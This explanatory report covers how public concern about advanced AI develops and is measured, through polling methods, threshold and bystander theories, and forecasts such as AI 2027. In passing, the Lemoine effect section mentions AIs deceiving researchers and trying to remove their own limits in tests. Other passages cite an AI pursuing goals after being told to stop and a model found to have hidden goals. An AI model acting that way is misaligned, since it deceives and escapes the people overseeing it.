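# How public awareness of advanced AI develops, and what triggers widespread concern

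## What public awareness and concern mean, and how they are measured

Public awareness of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is how much people outside the field have heard about what AI systems can do and what their makers are trying to build. Public concern is the worry those people report about it. Pollsters and political scientists study both, mostly with surveys and mostly in the United States, and borrow many of their methods from older work on the economy, foreign policy and climate change.

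The evidence bears on three questions: how attention to AI spreads from the few who follow it closely to everyone else, how daily life and economic shocks shape people's reactions, and whether broad concern comes only after a dramatic event or can build without one. It helps first to know what pollsters have measured when they report "concern."

### AGI, superintelligence and the state of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but people disagree about where to set the bar. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes scoring AI systems with the tests psychologists give to people, sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, sets a higher standard for a narrower range of tasks, requiring AI to be as good as most human experts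 at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. No test for AGI is generally accepted. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said AGI was here, but neither gave a definition or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Elon Musk announced in November 2026 that it had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). In the United States the word now has a second, official meaning. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which covers exactly the same technologies (MeriTalk, *Trump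 Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). More than two months later, Giella (2026) found that the term was still causing confusion (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An American who hears "superintelligence" in a survey today may picture either a machine beyond any human mind or the chatbot on their phone, which makes comparisons with surveys from before the order less reliable.

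The strongest AI models now do long stretches of expert work on their own. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from the 19th century. One Useful Thing, which is written by a professor, called the newest Claude "almost" AGI after it drafted a research paper better than the professor expects from second-year doctoral students, though the paper ran to 182 pages because the model never cut anything. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February survey for the Pew Research Center, a polling institute, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter use them daily.

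### Awareness, concern, salience and action

Commentary on public opinion about AI tends to conflate awareness, concern, salience, and action. Awareness is having heard of a development and knowing roughly what it is. Concern is the worry people report when surveyed about AI. Salience is how high they rank AI relative to other problems. Action is what they do about it, such as voting on the issue, writing to a legislator, attending a planning meeting, or canceling a subscription.

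Dana, a hypothetical poll respondent, is a bookkeeper who rents a flat in Ohio. When a pollster asks how worried she is about AI, she sincerely says she is very worried, because she has seen what the software does to bookkeeping. If the pollster had first asked her to name the most important problem facing the country, she would have said housing costs and not mentioned AI. She therefore counts as worried about AI, but not as someone who considers it the country's most important problem.

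Both answers are honest, and the political scientist Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, offers a way to write down why. Each issue has an importance, the weight a person gives it when judging politicians, and a person's weights add up to one. Each issue is also a problem to some degree, which is the gap between what the person wants and what the person is getting. Multiply the two and the result is how much of an "important problem" it is. The "most important problem" is whichever issue has the largest product. With made-up numbers for Dana:

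| Issue | Importance | Size of problem (0–10) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing costs | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Health care | 0.3 | 7 | 2.1 |
| AI | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 |

AI is the issue furthest from how Dana would like it to be, but it still ranks last. If rents fall, housing drops from 8 to 3 and its product to 1.5, so she names health care as her most important problem. If health care then improves from 7 to 4, its product falls to 1.2 and she names AI, although she has not changed her mind about AI.

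Conversely, an economic crisis can take an issue off voters' minds without easing their concern about it, as the political science site Good Authority says in a discussion of immigration. Wlezien found some evidence of this in Gallup polls from 1945 to 2000. Mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators worsened. Over the whole period, they also tended to fall when mentions of foreign affairs rose, though that trade-off held only up to the early 1970s. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does not solve this. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared the two wordings and found strikingly similar answers. So a change in AI's rank is weak evidence of a change in what people think about AI, unless one also knows how responses about other issues changed.

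Measuring action requires counting votes, letters, donations or attendance at meetings. A person who tells a pollster that AI will decide their vote has only stated an intention, and Good Authority notes that some researchers doubt how well the importance people state in surveys predicts their votes.

### Closed questions, open questions and traces

Most figures on awareness and concern come from closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults, asks how much people have "heard, read, or seen" about AI, with five choices from "a great deal" to "nothing at all". Very few now choose "nothing at all". But respondents are rating themselves, and someone who has seen many chatbot advertisements can truthfully answer "a great deal" without knowing what AGI is. Closed questions about worry also rely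 on self-ratings, and because the pollster has just brought up AI, the answers cannot show whether people had it on their minds beforehand.

To measure salience, pollsters therefore use an open-ended question. The standard version, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s, is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The words "country" and "today" matter a great deal for AI. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested how such wording affects answers about climate change. In September 2009 they randomly gave 906 American adults one of four wordings and recorded the first problem each person named.

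| Most important (or most serious) problem facing… | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
|---|---|---|
| the country today | 49% | 1% |
| the world today | 32% | 7% |
| the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| the world in the future if nothing is done to stop it | 10% | 25% |

Changing the question's wording moved the issue from near the bottom to the top, though nobody's opinion had changed. In a telephone survey that November, 2% of respondents named the issue when asked the traditional question and 21% did when asked the last, longer wording. Much of the worry about advanced AI is also about the whole world and the future, so the traditional question will probably undercount it. But that question is a fair guide to what people want dealt with now, and the longer wording steers them towards distant threats, so the higher figure isn't necessarily the true one.

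A single survey measures opinion at only one time, and long-run comparable data on AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). Its own charts rely on two questions that the polling firm YouGov repeats twice a year. In repeated cross-sections, the pollster surveys new people each time and compares the totals, which shows the net change but not who changed their answers. A panel surveys the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this in 2026, interviewing 1,241 of its 1,330 spring respondents again in the summer. The share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed. Yet the correlation between each person's two answers about AI's impact was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept to their position. So although the average was stable, a good many people were changing their answers in both directions,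 or had never held them very firmly. People also drop out of panels, and those who stay may start to notice AI because someone keeps asking them about it.

Either method depends on the question staying the same. Until 2025, Pew asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it. In 2026 it asked about several chatbots at once, and Gottfried and colleagues mark the change with a dotted line. Part of any jump across that line could come from the new wording.

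Instead of asking people questions, researchers can also study traces, the records people leave through everyday activity, such as page views, web searches and the aggregated usage data behind OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Traces arrive daily, and people don't alter them to please an interviewer. They are good for dating a burst of attention but poor at explaining it, since a person reading an encyclopedia article on AGI may be frightened, curious or doing homework. A trace series can also break when the measure changes, as when OpenAI reported monthly users in June 2026 and weekly users by December.

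### Samples and margins of error

A poll of a thousand people can represent a whole country if they are chosen at random. Pollsters do this with a probability sample, drawn from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind against 28 facts known from government data. The probability samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

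Much of the opt-in error comes from "bogus respondents", who click through for the reward and tend to answer yes to anything. In one opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true figure rounds to zero, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). Such respondents most distort estimates of rare attitudes and of young adults' views, which is a reason to distrust a startling opt-in result such as a high share of people in their twenties who expect AI to kill them. Screening helps, but Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found no single method that reliably solves the problem. Chatbots filling in surveys are a smaller problem so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged under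 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 firms, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth.

Opt-in polls are still useful for tracking trends if the firm keeps its method fixed and the bias stays roughly constant. Probability panels are also biased. All three in Pew Research Center's comparison overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 percentage points, because politically engaged people are more likely to join. Engaged people presumably also follow the news, so even good surveys may slightly overstate awareness of AI.

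Random samples also differ from the population by chance, and the margin of error describes by how much. A margin of plus or minus three points at the usual 95% level means that 95 of 100 such surveys would land within three points of the true figure. For an answer near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of people surveyed. For the 1,320 people in Annenberg's summer survey, that is 2.7 points. Pollsters then weight their samples, counting some people more heavily to match the population, which adds error. In this survey, weighting multiplies the variance by 1.67 and the margin by the square root of 1.67, raising the margin to about 3.5 points.

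Suppose that concern goes from 50% in one such survey to 53% in the next. Both figures have sampling error, so the margin of error on the change is larger than on either figure, at √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 8, so the increase can't be distinguished from noise. To detect a three-point change with this design, a pollster would need about 3,600 people in each survey. The share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by a similarly small 2.5 points between Annenberg's two surveys, with a range from −2.1 to +7.2. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 11.8 points, and even the low end of the range was 6.9.

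### The trouble with asking about extinction

A poll's margin of error doesn't account for people understanding the question in different ways. In spring 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". This wording combines how likely people think the outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million might answer "very concerned" because extinction would be so bad, and someone who puts it at one in five might give the same answer. The poll counts them together, although they would presumably want very different things from a government. People also answer the question they think the pollster has in mind, and some will say "very concerned" just to express that extinction matters. These effects probably raise the reported figure somewhat. Pollsters would get clearer answers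 by asking separately how likely people think extinction is, and by when, and then how much they worry about it.

Pew Research Center warns that agree-or-disagree statements bring a different bias, since people who are confused or have no opinion lean towards agreeing. Some changes of wording make little measurable difference, though. YouGov also asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, giving one group no context, telling a second that technology leaders had called for the pause, and giving a third the arguments on both sides. Support was 58%, 61% and 60% respectively, differences too small to distinguish from noise in groups of ordinary polling size. When Ipsos, another polling firm, asked about a temporary government ban on the use of AI, 44% were in favour. The lower support seems to reflect the difference between the two proposals.

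A more basic objection is that most people had never thought about AI and extinction until the pollster called, so their answers are easy to sway and have no bearing on how they vote. The reply is that most people lack settled views on most subjects, and that their first reaction shows which way they would lean if the issue became prominent. This seems right about the direction of opinion, but it gives much less reason to trust the exact percentage.

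## Theories of how alarm spreads and what sets it off

People tell pollsters in private what they think, but whether they also tell a colleague or a politician depends partly on what they see other people doing. Sociologists and psychologists have studied this influence since the 1960s, mostly to explain how people behave in riots and emergencies.

### Thresholds and cascades

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts the riot by breaking a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

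If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though the two crowds are almost identical.

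The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no choice whose downsides depend on how many others have already made it. Granovetter lists strikes, rumours, votes and walking out of a dull lecture as examples. Saying at work that advanced AI frightens you is plausibly another, since you risk looking odd if you say it first but not if dozens of colleagues already have.

In the general version, F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by round t. Everyone whose threshold is r(t) or lower has joined by the next round, so r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops when F(r) = r, because nobody new has a reason to join.

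Real thresholds probably bunch around some middle value, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. The result depends on how spread out the thresholds are. With a standard deviation of 12, the riot stops growing at about four people. With a standard deviation of 13, the running total goes 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94, 100. The group grows slowly for nine rounds, then jumps from 23 to 100 in three more. The average threshold is the same in both cases, so it can't predict which outcome will occur.

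Friendships can change whether a person joins. Someone who will join once half of a 100-person crowd has joined would stay out at 48. But if 15 of that person's 20 friends in the crowd are among the 48, and each friend counts double, the tally becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. So alarm could spread through a profession or a town while the rest of the country stays quiet. Friendships can also stop a chain reaction. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result fell from 100 rioters to one.

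Chance also affects how far a riot spreads. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person will riot alone. Just over half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while the rest produce at least two and may produce many more, even though all the crowds are drawn from the same population.

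For AI, this means that public silence is poor evidence that people are unworried, and that a sudden outcry need not mean many people have changed their minds. A serious weakness of the model is that thresholds are hard to measure beforehand, so it can explain almost any outcome afterwards but can't predict when one will happen. Granovetter also takes people's preferences as given and, in the basic version, assumes that people who join never leave.

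### The smoke-filled room

Everyone in a crowd can see who is rioting, but worry is harder to see. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room and fed smoke in through a wall vent to see who would report it.

| Who was in the room | Reports of the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |
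| Three ordinary students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each student in the groups of three (bottom row) had acted independently, with the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). But five of the eight groups did not report it, even as it grew thick enough to make them cough.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is uneasy but keeps a calm face so as not to look foolish, sees that the others look calm too, and concludes that there is probably nothing wrong. The students gave other reasons. *Beyond Fire Alarms* (Grace, 2021) quotes passages from the original report in which those who stayed had decided the smoke was steam, or smog, or in two cases a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. If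 other people's calm reassured them without their noticing, a survey cannot find pluralistic ignorance by asking about it, because people reassured in this way will simply report being unworried.

Embarrassment can't be the only explanation. In an earlier experiment by Latané and Darley, students heard someone having a seizure in another room. Those who thought they were the only listener reacted more than three times as fast as those who thought others could hear, even though the other listeners could not see them. Latané and Darley also proposed diffusion of responsibility, which FORRT's *Bystander Effect* describes as each person in a group assuming that others will step in. This seems to fit AI at least as well as embarrassment does, because someone who reads that the technology might be dangerous can reasonably suppose that governments and engineers are dealing with it.

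Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, reviewed studies going back to the 1960s and confirmed that the presence of others makes people less likely to help, but not in certain dangerous emergencies. Obvious danger seems to overcome the inhibition. So pluralistic ignorance should be strongest while the evidence about AI is ambiguous, and it should weaken if the danger becomes obvious. Published polls should also weaken it, but only if worried people read them and learn how many others are worried.

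### Does AGI have a fire alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, turned the smoke experiment into an argument about AGI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay, which MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), has shaped much of the later debate. Yudkowsky observes that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people who would sit through the smoke get up for the alarm. He attributes this to common knowledge. Everyone has heard the alarm and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody loses face by leaving.

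On this argument, AGI will never have such a bell, because every sign of it will remain open to dispute. The argument rests partly on history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people closest to an invention can't see it coming, everyone else is less likely to, since progress depends on what the best-informed team knows and most people know less.

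Yudkowsky also thinks that experts who call AGI distant are mostly reporting how hard their work feels with today's tools, and that it will always feel hard because companies don't pay experts to do easy things. At one conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Expert surveys were also inconsistent. Researchers asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked about every *task* gave the same chance within 44 years. Some of that gap may come from the survey's design, since the first group had just answered a series of questions about increasingly difficult occupations.

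People reinterpret each milestone once AI reaches it. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess takes less general intelligence than many had supposed. People can draw the same lesson about the next milestone. Yudkowsky concluded that people waiting for a clear signal will keep waiting until AGI is running.

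Yudkowsky's argument has held up well on milestones. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close: winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test (fooling people in conversation), making art and driving cars. AI reached them without most people concluding that AGI was near. The explainer gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as an example of a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and people still disagree about how close AGI is. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a running AGI, but even that now seems doubtful. When two technology executives said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, people turned to arguing about what the word means.

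However, Yudkowsky was writing mainly about when researchers would feel free to act, and his inference from "no agreed signal" to "no general alarm" is weaker than the premise itself. If many people became worried without an agreed signal, the premise would still hold but the conclusion would be in doubt. Yudkowsky did allow for a public panic, but he expected it to arise coincidentally from bad reasoning, perhaps after a Hollywood film.

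Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, disputes that step. Grace accepts that people hide fear in company but doubts nearly everything else, starting with the claim about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting among calm actors stayed even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths shop in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had wanted to finish their meals though they could smell smoke and hear the alarm. Grace suspects that when alarms do empty a building, it is often because an authority has ordered people out, the noise is unbearable, or people were asleep and hadn't noticed the fire, and that common knowledge plays a smaller part.

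Grace describes a gradual escalation in place of the alarm. Someone asks lightly whether anyone else can smell something. If the others laugh, the conversation moves on. If someone says "yes, actually", the next remark can be a little more serious, and eventually somebody gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace's examples include the ozone layer, where a few scientists' suspicions led to a supportive report from the US National Academy of Sciences in 1976 and then to national bans on the responsible chemicals. Another is recombinant DNA, where worry about a few experiments grew, despite opposition, into the Asilomar conference on the risks. Grace knows of no single moment in either case that made caution respectable.

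This is close to Granovetter's threshold model, but it spells out the steps. The first person to speak faces the most embarrassment, and everyone after that faces less. Grace adds that people who have left the building and people who have stayed inside may come to dislike each other, which the threshold model leaves out. Being worried then marks a person as belonging to one camp, which makes it easier for some people to join and harder for others.

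How far a worry spreads may depend on who took it up first. Grace thinks a statement by a respected person does more than a technical advance. A nervous person can point out that "Stephen Hawking now says AI is a problem" and leave him responsible for the judgement. If that is right, statements by prominent people will set off more public concern than benchmark results will.

Grace's history is less reassuring than it first appears. Ozone and recombinant DNA began with small groups of scientists persuading other scientists and officials, so they show that institutions can act without an alarm, but not that most people will become worried. Escalation also takes time, and Grace says in a footnote that the moment for coordinated action on AI will probably come too late. The two writers therefore disagree more about whether concern grows in the meantime, which repeated surveys can check, than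 about how things will turn out.

### What an event adds

None of this explains why an issue gains wide public attention in a particular month. The economist Anthony Downs offered an answer in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), written while Americans were first taking up the environment as a cause. He thought public attention to many domestic problems passes through five stages.

1. Before the public notices, the problem already exists and may be at its worst. Specialists and interest groups are alarmed, and few others are.
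2. A dramatic event, or something else, brings "alarmed discovery". Along with the alarm comes enthusiasm, because people believe that the country can fix the problem quickly if it tries, without changing much else.
3. People find out what a solution costs. It will take a great deal of money, and it will take something away from groups who do well out of the way things are.
4. Interest declines. Some people lose heart, some find the subject threatening and push it away, some are bored, and by now another issue is usually entering its second stage.
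5. The problem goes into a long twilight with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes created during the excitement carry on, and attention on average stays higher than it was before the discovery.

Downs thought an issue was likely to follow this path if it had three features: most people don't suffer from the problem, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the subject isn't exciting enough to hold an audience for long. AI has the second feature, since many people use chatbots and some very large companies depend on selling them. It probably has the first for now, too. But AI produces new surprises so often that the public may not get bored with it, and if many people start losing their jobs to it, the harm will no longer be limited to a minority. So the cycle is a good guess for how worry about extinction will develop, since nobody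 has experienced it, but a worse guess for worry about work.

Downs says little about which events start the second stage. The political scientist Thomas Birkland addressed that question in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected American politics. Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and the harm falls on an identifiable place or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at practically the same time, so officials have no chance to prepare their account of it first.

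Much of what worries people about AI fails this test. Job losses build up over months and across many places. Capabilities improve with every release. When a model misbehaves in a laboratory, the company that built it usually finds out first and announces it in its own words. A chatbot's part in one person's death comes closer to passing, but the public often learns of it long afterwards, through a lawsuit.

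Birkland also found that an event's effect on policy depends partly on whether an organized group is ready to use it. Earthquakes had a community of engineers and scientists who knew what they wanted from Congress and used each disaster to press for it. Hurricanes had no such community, and discussion after a hurricane tended to stay with relief for the victims. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is perhaps the clearest example of how preparation matters. Congress had argued over oil spill law for more than a decade, and bills were ready when the tanker ran aground. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The response to an AI incident may likewise depend on who already has a proposal written and which worry it addresses.

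The size of the reaction often has little to do with the number of people hurt. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues, tries to explain why by comparing news of a risk to a radio signal passing through a series of stations. Scientists, journalists, activists, officials and families each receive news of an accident or a report and pass it on. They strengthen or weaken parts of it by choosing what to mention, repeating it, adding a picture or attaching blame. People then act on the version that reaches them. They stop buying a product, demand a law or lose trust in a regulator, and these effects spread from the victims to the company, then to its industry, and sometimes to other technologies. The same process can also reduce concern. Indoor radon, a natural gas that causes lung cancer, has never frightened people in proportion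 to the number it kills.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic argued that an accident matters for what it signals as well as for the damage it does. A train crash may kill many people and change little, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system can cause a far larger reaction, because people take it as a sign of what else might happen. In Slovic's surveys, dread and unfamiliarity separated the hazards people feared from those they tolerated. Dread covers catastrophe, fatal consequences and lack of control, while unfamiliarity covers risks that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

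By this account, even a fairly minor AI accident could set off a very large reaction, because AI is new, few people understand it, and its own developers often can't explain why a model did what it did. But chatbots are now part of many people's day, and that familiarity should reduce the reaction. People may already see a chatbot's blunder more like the train crash, as a familiar kind of failure. Like the threshold model, the theory of social amplification is much better at explaining a reaction after it has happened than at predicting which of many incidents will cause one.

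### If AI visibly acts for itself

Several people who write about AI risk have made their own predictions about public alarm. They draw on the same mechanisms, sometimes without naming them.

Seth Herd's *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, a post from late 2024, predicts that attitudes will shift suddenly. Herd thinks most people who say they aren't worried about AGI are picturing a chatbot that only answers when spoken to, not an intelligent system that has lasting goals and acts on them. People who work in AI tend to scoff at talk of extinction because they think of the systems they know. Other people think of AI from films, which does have those properties, and often say at once that building it sounds dangerous. Because they already believe this, they would only need a reason to think that such a machine is here to become worried.

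Once it is, Herd expects a few people to find it creepy and tell their friends, and alarm to spread within weeks, as it did over COVID-19. This is a threshold cascade with a specific trigger. Herd thinks clumsy AI agents, too weak to be dangerous but human enough to be unsettling, might trigger it in time, and names job losses as another possible cause.

People probably do fear a system with goals of its own more readily than a very good text predictor. But the argument depends on people noticing when AI becomes more agentic, and so far that has happened gradually. Models that work alone for hours do so for customers who asked them to, which makes them look more like staff than like the machines in films. COVID-19 was also killing people, in numbers that doubled within days, whereas an AI that acts on its own initiative may not visibly hurt anyone.

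If present attitudes tell us little about later ones, as Herd's title states, they give no more reason to expect panic than indifference. And whenever a new system doesn't alarm people, someone who predicts alarm can say that it wasn't yet advanced enough. To be testable, the prediction would have to specify in advance which behaviour will cause alarm, such as an AI continuing to pursue a goal after its owner has told it to stop.

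Herd's main worry about the aftermath is polarisation. One commenter on the post guessed that 10% to 50% of the public would want AI banned whatever the consequences, with Republicans supporting faster development and Democrats supporting safety. If that happened, the cascade would spread through one camp but not the other, much as Grace's account of rival groups suggests.

### The Lemoine effect

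Yudkowsky now argues something close to the reverse of Herd's view. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's website has a page called *The Lemoine Effect*, named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology isn't there yet. When the technology does get there, the alarm is hard to raise again because everyone remembers it as silly.

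Their main example is machine consciousness. For decades science fiction treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a clear threshold, and decent characters took it seriously. Real chatbots began making such claims by imitating human text, which probably had nothing to do with feelings, and companies then instructed their models to treat the question as open. They say the first cases of AIs deceiving researchers or trying to remove their own limits were also small, harmless and a little absurd, and researchers got used to them.

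Another page, *Will there be warning shots?*, extends the argument from odd behaviour to disasters. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the early signs may never look proportionate to the danger. A true superintelligence would not fail on its first attempt, so any disaster that people survive will come from a weaker system, and they may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, companies could say that the real problem was bad people and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

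The Lemoine effect and Grace's escalation both begin with one person speaking up before there is proof, but they predict opposite results. Grace expects this to make it easier for the next person to speak, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the next person to have to explain why this time is different. In Granovetter's terms, they disagree about whether a failed alarm lowers or raises other people's thresholds for speaking up. Probably both happen, and which effect is stronger seems likely to depend on whether the early claim later looks foolish or merely premature.

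*If Anyone Builds It* lists incidents that people once said would shock the world, and points out that the world did nothing. People may have become hardened to such news, or most may never have heard of the incidents. The second explanation is likely, since the incidents happened in test environments and appeared mainly in technical reports. To separate the two, a survey experiment could describe a new incident to people who already knew of earlier ones and to people who didn't, then compare their reactions after allowing for how much each group worried to begin with. If the Lemoine effect is real, the first group should react less.

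Public indifference is not permanent either. Attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, even though people had been making the same claim, and others dismissing it, for well over a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares say that opinion might turn without a disaster, because of a new AI ability, a social side effect of AI or even their own book. Their most persuasive point is that an event helps those who are ready for it. For example, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do it. Birkland found the same pattern with earthquakes.

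### When leaders are in danger too

Some advocates of stricter AI policy think the discussion of warning shots rests on bad comparisons. Politicians could safely wait for most of the disasters that led to reform, they argue, because the victims were other people, and acting early would have cost money and made enemies. Advanced AI could kill everyone in a single incident, including presidents, and nobody can promise that a smaller incident would come first. Leaders who understood this would treat it like a possible war with a rival power, which they prepare for without first losing a city. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to get rid of them.

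This reasoning about incentives is sound, and it explains how strong action could come without broad public concern. But it depends almost entirely on having "leaders who understood this". A politician who hears that some experts expect catastrophe and others find the idea ridiculous is in the same position as the people in the smoke-filled room, with colleagues to watch and a reputation to protect. Leaders also have strong reasons to prefer the reassuring experts, because AI brings investment and military strength.

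None of the theories about how alarm spreads predicts what people will demand once they are alarmed. Alarm about AI could speed up its development as easily as slow it down. The governments that understood what an atomic bomb could do responded by building one, and the disarmament talks failed. Fear of a weapon is hard to separate from fear that a rival will get it first, and the second fear is often stronger. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 frightened Americans, and within a year Congress passed a law to train more scientists and engineers.

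### What *AI 2027* forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is one of the few predictions about public concern that include some numbers and dates. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, month by month towards superintelligence. In late 2026, AI has disrupted the job market for junior programmers, many people fear that their own jobs will be next, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo saying that the company's newest model has goals of its own. The public is already suspicious of AI, and a huge backlash follows. By then, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

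That last figure is bolder than it may look. It refers to Gallup's traditional question, and in the 2009 wording experiment only 1% of people asked that question named global warming or the environment. For AI to reach a fifth of all answers, it would have to become a leading national issue, or the other leading issues would have to fade. The date is still ten months away. The authors described one path in detail and did not claim that each step was likely.

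In the scenario, worry about jobs comes first and prepares people for the leak. The backlash begins when an insider leaks a document, without anyone having died. It pushes the government into closer oversight, but a small committee still decides whether to slow down. The scenario apparently predicts that public concern will be large, late and only partly effective.

The table compares the predictions. Some entries, especially those on how long concern lasts, are inferences from the theory, because its author did not address the point.

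| Theory | When alarm comes | How large it gets | Whether it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | No date; a long quiet period, then a rush | Anything from one person to everyone | Not in the basic version, which lets nobody leave |
| Pluralistic ignorance | When someone makes private worry visible | Up to the level of worry people were hiding | Can return if the worried go quiet again |
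| No fire alarm (Yudkowsky) | No agreed signal before AGI; a panic only by coincidence | Possibly large, but aimed at minor dangers | No prediction |
| Gradual escalation (Grace) | Early, and well before proof | Grows in steps and may split into camps | Yes, if others laugh it off |
| Issue-attention cycle | After a dramatic event or some other discovery | Briefly very wide | Yes, as costs become clear, to a level above the old one |
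| Focusing events | Straight after a sudden, visible harm | Depends on organised groups with a proposal ready | Quickly, unless those groups turn it into law |
| Social amplification | After an event that people read as a sign of worse to come | Out of proportion to the harm, in either direction | Slowly where trust has gone |
| Visible agency (Herd) | When AI plainly acts on goals of its own | Large within weeks, unless politics splits it | No prediction |
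| Lemoine effect | Late or never | Smaller with each repetition | Quickly |
| Threat to leaders | When leaders believe they could die too | Need not involve the public | Lasts as long as the belief |
| *AI 2027* | Protest in late 2026, backlash in October 2027 | 10,000 marchers, then 20% naming AI as the top problem | No figure |

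## Repeated surveys: how many people worry, and where AI ranks

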